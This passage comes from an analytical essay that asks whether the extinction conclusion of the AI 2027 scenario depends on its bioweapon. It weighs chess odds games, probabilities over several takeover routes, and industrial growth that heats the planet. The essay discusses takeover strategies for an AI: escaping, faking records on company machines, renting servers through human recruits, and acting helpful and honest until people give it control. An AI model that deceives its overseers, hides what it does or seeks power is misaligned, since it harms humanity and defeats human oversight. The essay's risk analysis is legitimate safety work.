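| Knight | Navara, March 2024 | Mostly 3 minutes | 3–7 |
| Knight | Liang, December 2024 | Mostly 3 minutes | 9.5–4.5 |
| Knight | Benjamin, January 2025 | 60 minutes | 3.5–4.5 |
| Knight | Caruana, January 2025 | 3 minutes | 8.5–0.5 |
| Knight | Nakamura, May 2025 | A few minutes | 14–2 |
| Rook | Nakamura | 3 minutes | 9.5–4.5 |
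| Rook | 17 players in Jerusalem, November 2025 | 90 minutes | 22–9 |
| Queen, in return for a knight | Jeffery Xiong, March 2026 | 3 minutes | 14–20 |

The humans also get at least a second for each move, and up to 30 seconds in the long games. Xiong won a $300 prize for his result. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), the players had played more than 400 games at that speed, and nobody else managed even an equal score.

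These results support both sides of the argument. They show that a much better player can overcome a handicap that looks decisive, and that estimates of how large a handicap is safe can become outdated within a year. In the Jerusalem games, humans won only when their accuracy was at least 97% on the website's own measure. The program gradually reduced its disadvantage and waited for one serious mistake.

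But the humans did much better when they had time to think. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) estimates that without a rook, the program performs like a player rated 2,909 in blitz, but only 2,321 in long games. In long games at knight odds, the program should score about 50% against a grandmaster rated about 2,600. The standard Elo formula gives a player rated 2,850 an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−250/400)), or about 81%, under the same conditions. So the best humans probably have the advantage in long games if they start a knight ahead.

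It is unclear how much time humanity would have to plan and respond. Agent-5 thinks 200 times as fast as a person, so people would always be short of time to plan. But both sides would need time to build factories and power lines, and people could use that time to respond if they knew they were in a conflict. One of titotal's readers objected that a malevolent AI would not reveal itself when it was weakest.

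The odds versions of Leela also had the advantage of practice. By December 2025 they had played more than a million games against people, and their developers had adjusted them along the way. An AI attacking humanity would have to succeed on its first serious attempt, or at least survive a failure. It could rehearse in simulations, but nobody knows how well the simulations would predict the behaviour of eight billion people.

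Kokotajlo has a simpler reply to the odds games. He wrote that in the race ending the AIs are the superior player "AND they have the better hand of cards". By 2030 humanity is in the weaker position, so games in which the stronger player starts behind have little bearing on Consensus-1. They are more relevant to December 2027, when Agent-5 has the skill but humans still have the factories and the weapons. Unlike a chess player who starts without a queen, Agent-5 can improve its position by waiting for humans to hand these over, and it does. The disagreement is then about whether people would really hand them over.

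Even if the chess analogy were perfect, it would support only the conclusion that AI takes over, not that it kills everyone. Checkmate often leaves many of the loser's pieces on the board, so predicting that Stockfish will win does not mean predicting that it will capture them all.

### Counting routes

Another argument that the extinction conclusion does not depend on the method is that an AI would have many routes to power, so the failure of one would not save anybody. People criticise AI 2027 for containing too many specific details. Sotala (2018) responded to the same complaint about earlier stories of AI takeover in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* by collecting alternatives, any one of which could lead to disaster.

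An AI might become dangerous by rapidly growing more intelligent in general, or just by becoming very good at one thing, such as hacking or manipulation. It might escape, or its developers might release it for profit, out of desperation or because they trust it. It might also stay officially confined but give a company such good advice that no employee would risk ignoring it.

Karnofsky adds further routes in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. AIs would need somewhere to run where people couldn't switch them off. They could recruit people to rent property and servers for them, fake the records on a company's machines so that the work there looked normal, or defend a piece of land with military drones they already operated. In a later interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he suggested that an AI's best strategy might be to do nothing except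 be as helpful and honest as possible until people had put it in charge of everything. He compared this to a satirical article in *The Onion* about a terrorist plot to sit back and enjoy the collapse of the United States.

If three independent routes each have a 50% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. But if all three also require the same thing, such as AIs that can coordinate with each other, and that is only 50% likely, the total falls to 0.5 × 0.875, or about 44%. Seven more routes would raise the first figure to 99.9% but the second only to just under 50%, because the total can't exceed the probability of the shared requirement.

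Karnofsky's routes all assume that humans keep building AIs that coordinate to overthrow them. This is reasonable in an essay about what would happen next, but Davidson and Finnveden disagreed about coordination under Kokotajlo's post. In the interview, Karnofsky guessed that many of the obstacles to a takeover would come from AIs at different companies having to coordinate. He still thought humanity would be in great trouble if nearly all of them were trying to take over, even for different reasons.

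The 87.5% figure also depends on the routes failing for unrelated reasons. If one cause, such as an honest AI watching the others, would block all three, they might all work or all fail together, and the chance would be 50%. The figure also depends on the AI being able to try all three. An AI that loses its servers after its first failed attempt can use only one route, so having three helps only if it can tell in advance which will work.

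Writers on AI risk disagree about whether to multiply the probabilities of the steps needed for catastrophe or list the different ways it could happen. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), divided the path to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and multiplied their probabilities to get about 5%. In the fifth step, to which he gave 40%, misaligned AIs that seek power permanently disempower nearly all of humanity, by means he does not specify. Soares replied that a good outcome requires many things to go right, and any one failure could be enough to cause ruin.

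Both structures can distort an estimate. Someone who lists six things that must all go wrong for disaster to happen, and gives each a 70% chance, gets a 12% chance of disaster (0.7⁶), while someone who lists six things that must all go right to avoid it, and gives each the same 70%, gets an 88% chance of disaster (1 − 0.7⁶). People tend to avoid extreme probabilities for individual steps, so the choice of list can largely determine the answer.

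The EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* describes both kinds of model as simplifications, since a real disaster can depend on a mixture of the two. The case for extinction in AI 2027 is a mixture of this kind:

extinction = power **and** motive **and** (pathogens **or** drones **or** starvation **or** something else)

The list in brackets shows why removing the pathogens makes so little difference, and why the argument still fails if power or motive is unlikely, however many methods are added.

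### Extinction without a weapon

If industrial growth alone could make the Earth uninhabitable, an AI would not need to find every survivor. Examples of this route to extinction include the boiling oceans and ruined crops that Yudkowsky and Soares describe, and the greenhouse gases that RAND considered. AI 2027 comes close to it, because Consensus-1 kills people when it runs out of space to build.

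By a rough calculation, a robot economy's growth could become deadly within six years. Suppose the economy starts out using as much energy as humanity does now, about 20 terawatts (20 trillion watts), gets it all from the sun and doubles in size every year. A solar farm produces about 10 watts per square metre of land, averaged over day and night, so the robots would start with solar farms covering about 2 million square kilometres, roughly the area of Mexico. After six doublings they would need 128 million of the 149 million square kilometres of land on Earth. Farming would have ended before then unless the AI left room for it.

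The AI could build reactors instead, which use much less land, but nearly all the energy they produced would end up as heat. After ten doublings, the robots would add about 17% to the roughly 120,000 terawatts of sunlight the Earth absorbs. If surface temperature rises with the fourth root of the heat the planet has to get rid of, the average would eventually increase by about 11°C. People might survive that near the poles. After twelve doublings, the increase would be about 40°C, and people would not survive outdoors anywhere.

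These figures leave out many complications, and the AI might stop well before then. Machines also work worse in the heat, and an AI with cheap rockets could move its growth into space. But on these assumptions, an economy the size of ours would need no more than about twelve years of growth to leave the planet without people.

Industrial growth would also reach the groups most likely to survive a pandemic. A forest people who avoid outsiders can escape a disease, but they could not escape the loss of their forest. A submarine crew can wait three months for an infection to pass, but waiting would not help if solar panels covered the farmland. Industrial growth therefore supports the extinction conclusion much better than the chess analogy or a long list of routes to power does.

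Industrial growth does not lead to extinction under all conditions, however. People would notice when the panels reached their farms, and they would try to stop the construction. The AI would not need a weapon designed to kill everyone, but it would still need enough force to overpower humanity, and it would have to be unconcerned enough to keep building as people starved.

Another alternative to the bioweapon does not necessarily lead to extinction. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* agrees with most of the race ending but doubts that the AI "would need to design a bioweapon or otherwise explicitly kill everyone". The commentary gives one researcher's opinions, not those of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as a whole. The researcher expects the AI to replace people with more efficient tools and subject those who remain to extreme domestication, using ordinary robots to kill them when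 necessary. If most people are domesticated, they or their descendants might live on in some form.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts a single decisive event, such as an attack by a superintelligence, with a slower process in which smaller disruptions build on one another until society can no longer recover. The slower process broadens the case for catastrophe, but it might end in collapse or permanent dependence and leave many people alive.

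### What a sceptic may ask for

Someone who doubts that an AI could kill everyone may want to see one method that would work. RAND's team looked for such a method. Cody Albert, a commenter on Kokotajlo's post, thought it unfair to ask for this, because naming the method a superintelligence would probably use requires thinking like one. He thought AI 2027 used a bioweapon simply because people can easily imagine it. Another commenter suspected that arguments about methods are really arguments about how much smarter than people an AI would be.

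Albert is right that nobody should have to predict the AI's actual plan, but a sceptic can still ask for some evidence that causing human extinction is possible. Intelligence cannot make an impossible task possible, just as even the strongest chess player cannot win from a position with a forced draw. With Stockfish, millions of finished games provide evidence that winning is possible, so nobody needs to see the winning moves in advance. There is no comparable record for human extinction.

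A better precedent might be the species that humans have wiped out. People have driven many animals extinct without intending to, mostly by hunting them or taking their habitat, and animals such as the dodo could not have understood how it happened. But people have tried for centuries to get rid of rats, with little success outside islands. Greater intelligence gave humans control over nearly every large animal. But the animals most likely to die out were rare, confined to one place or unable to live near people, whereas humans are numerous and widespread.

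How much evidence a sceptic can reasonably demand depends on whether the AI controls industry. If it does, the calculation about solar panels and heat already shows that it could cause extinction just by continuing to build. A sceptic could still dispute the AI's motives or how it got the factories. The sceptic has a stronger case if the AI has no industry of its own, because disease alone would probably leave survivors and the AI might stop working before it could kill them. Nobody has explained how it would overcome these problems beyond saying that it would think of something.

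The sceptic may also object that nothing could count against the claim. If critics refute the pathogen scenario, its defenders can switch to drones, then to nanotechnology, and finally to a method nobody has thought of. Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu called their critique of Yudkowsky and Soares's book "Unfalsifiable stories of doom", and 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* lists that critique among the main responses to the book.

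Failed searches for a method should lower confidence that one exists, at least a little. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that an adequate method exists, and that a careful search would find an existing method 60% of the time. If the search finds nothing, that chance falls to 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5), or about 29%. Someone who thinks the search would find an existing method only 10% of the time should lower the estimate to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.5), or about 47%.

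Demski's view is close to the second case. It is consistent, but it also limits what a story can prove. If people are so unlikely to think of a superintelligence's methods that their failed attempts prove little, a vivid story about a dormant disease should also prove little unless its method would really work. A writer who uses the bioweapon to make extinction more believable cannot treat its refutation as irrelevant.

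People can also test parts of the claim before any attack, by finding out whether AIs resist shutdown, whether AIs from different companies work together against their users, and how much of a supply chain robots can run without human help. Evidence against any of these would weaken the premise that the AI can overpower humanity, whatever weapons it might prefer. A review in Lawfare lists whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity as one of three open questions that Yudkowsky and Soares do not, and perhaps cannot, conclusively answer.

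### Takeover, mass death and extinction

The case for takeover depends least on the method. Skill matters in every kind of contest, people might give an AI power voluntarily, and the AI only has to reach a position where nobody can remove it. Showing that the bioweapon wouldn't work would not undermine this part of AI 2027, where humans lose control more than two years before anyone releases a pathogen. The case for takeover would be weaker if there were evidence that people would notice and stop handing over power, or that rival AIs would expose one another.

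Causing mass death requires even less intelligence from the AI. Sotala points out that anyone authorized to use a nuclear power's arsenal could start a third world war without superhuman ability. Mass death could also happen without a takeover. He argues that if several AIs each fear that another will act first, one might attack despite poor chances of success because its chances would be even worse later. Such an AI could kill hundreds of millions of people and still fail to take over.

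He counts ten million deaths as a catastrophe, but that is only about one person in 800, far short of extinction. Many of the routes he lists lead to outcomes on that scale or to a gradual loss of control, so they cannot all count as separate routes to extinction. Karnofsky's routes to defeat have the same limitation.

Extinction does depend on the method to some extent, because every plausible way of killing the last survivors requires control of industry. The conclusion therefore depends on the robot economy but not on the pathogens, to which Kokotajlo and colleagues say they are not attached.

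### Where the method still matters

Even if the extinction conclusion doesn't depend on the method, the method still matters because it affects how many people survive and for how long. A pathogen might leave 10,000 or 20,000 people alive in isolated groups. Whether drones then came after them would matter a great deal to those people, and possibly to the species. An AI that kept building without attacking people might leave billions alive for years.

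The methods also differ in how much warning they give. The silent infection in AI 2027 gives none, whereas people would see solar panels spreading over farmland. That warning would help only if some army or rival AI could still fight back.

The method also affects the timing. An AI that used disease to weaken humanity could strike before it had many robots, while one that relied on industrial growth would need to build its factories first and then perhaps spend another decade doubling them. Critics who expect robots to arrive slowly therefore have a good argument against industrial growth causing extinction in the 2030s, but a weaker one against an early attack that kills most people.

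Finally, the method determines which defences are worth building. In the example with three routes and one shared precondition, completely blocking one route reduces the risk from 43.75% to 37.5%. Halving the probability of the precondition reduces it to about 22%. By this reasoning, work that makes AIs trustworthy, or prevents them from coordinating or running industry without humans, reduces the risk much more than a defence against any single weapon.

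Blocking the first route also helps less than blocking the last. Blocking a second reduces the risk by another 12.5 percentage points, and blocking the third eliminates the remaining 25. A defence against pathogens may therefore look almost worthless alone but be very valuable as part of a set, if people can identify the whole set. Demski would expect them to miss something. Masks and clean air would still be useful against natural pandemics, human attackers, and an AI that had not yet learned to live without people.
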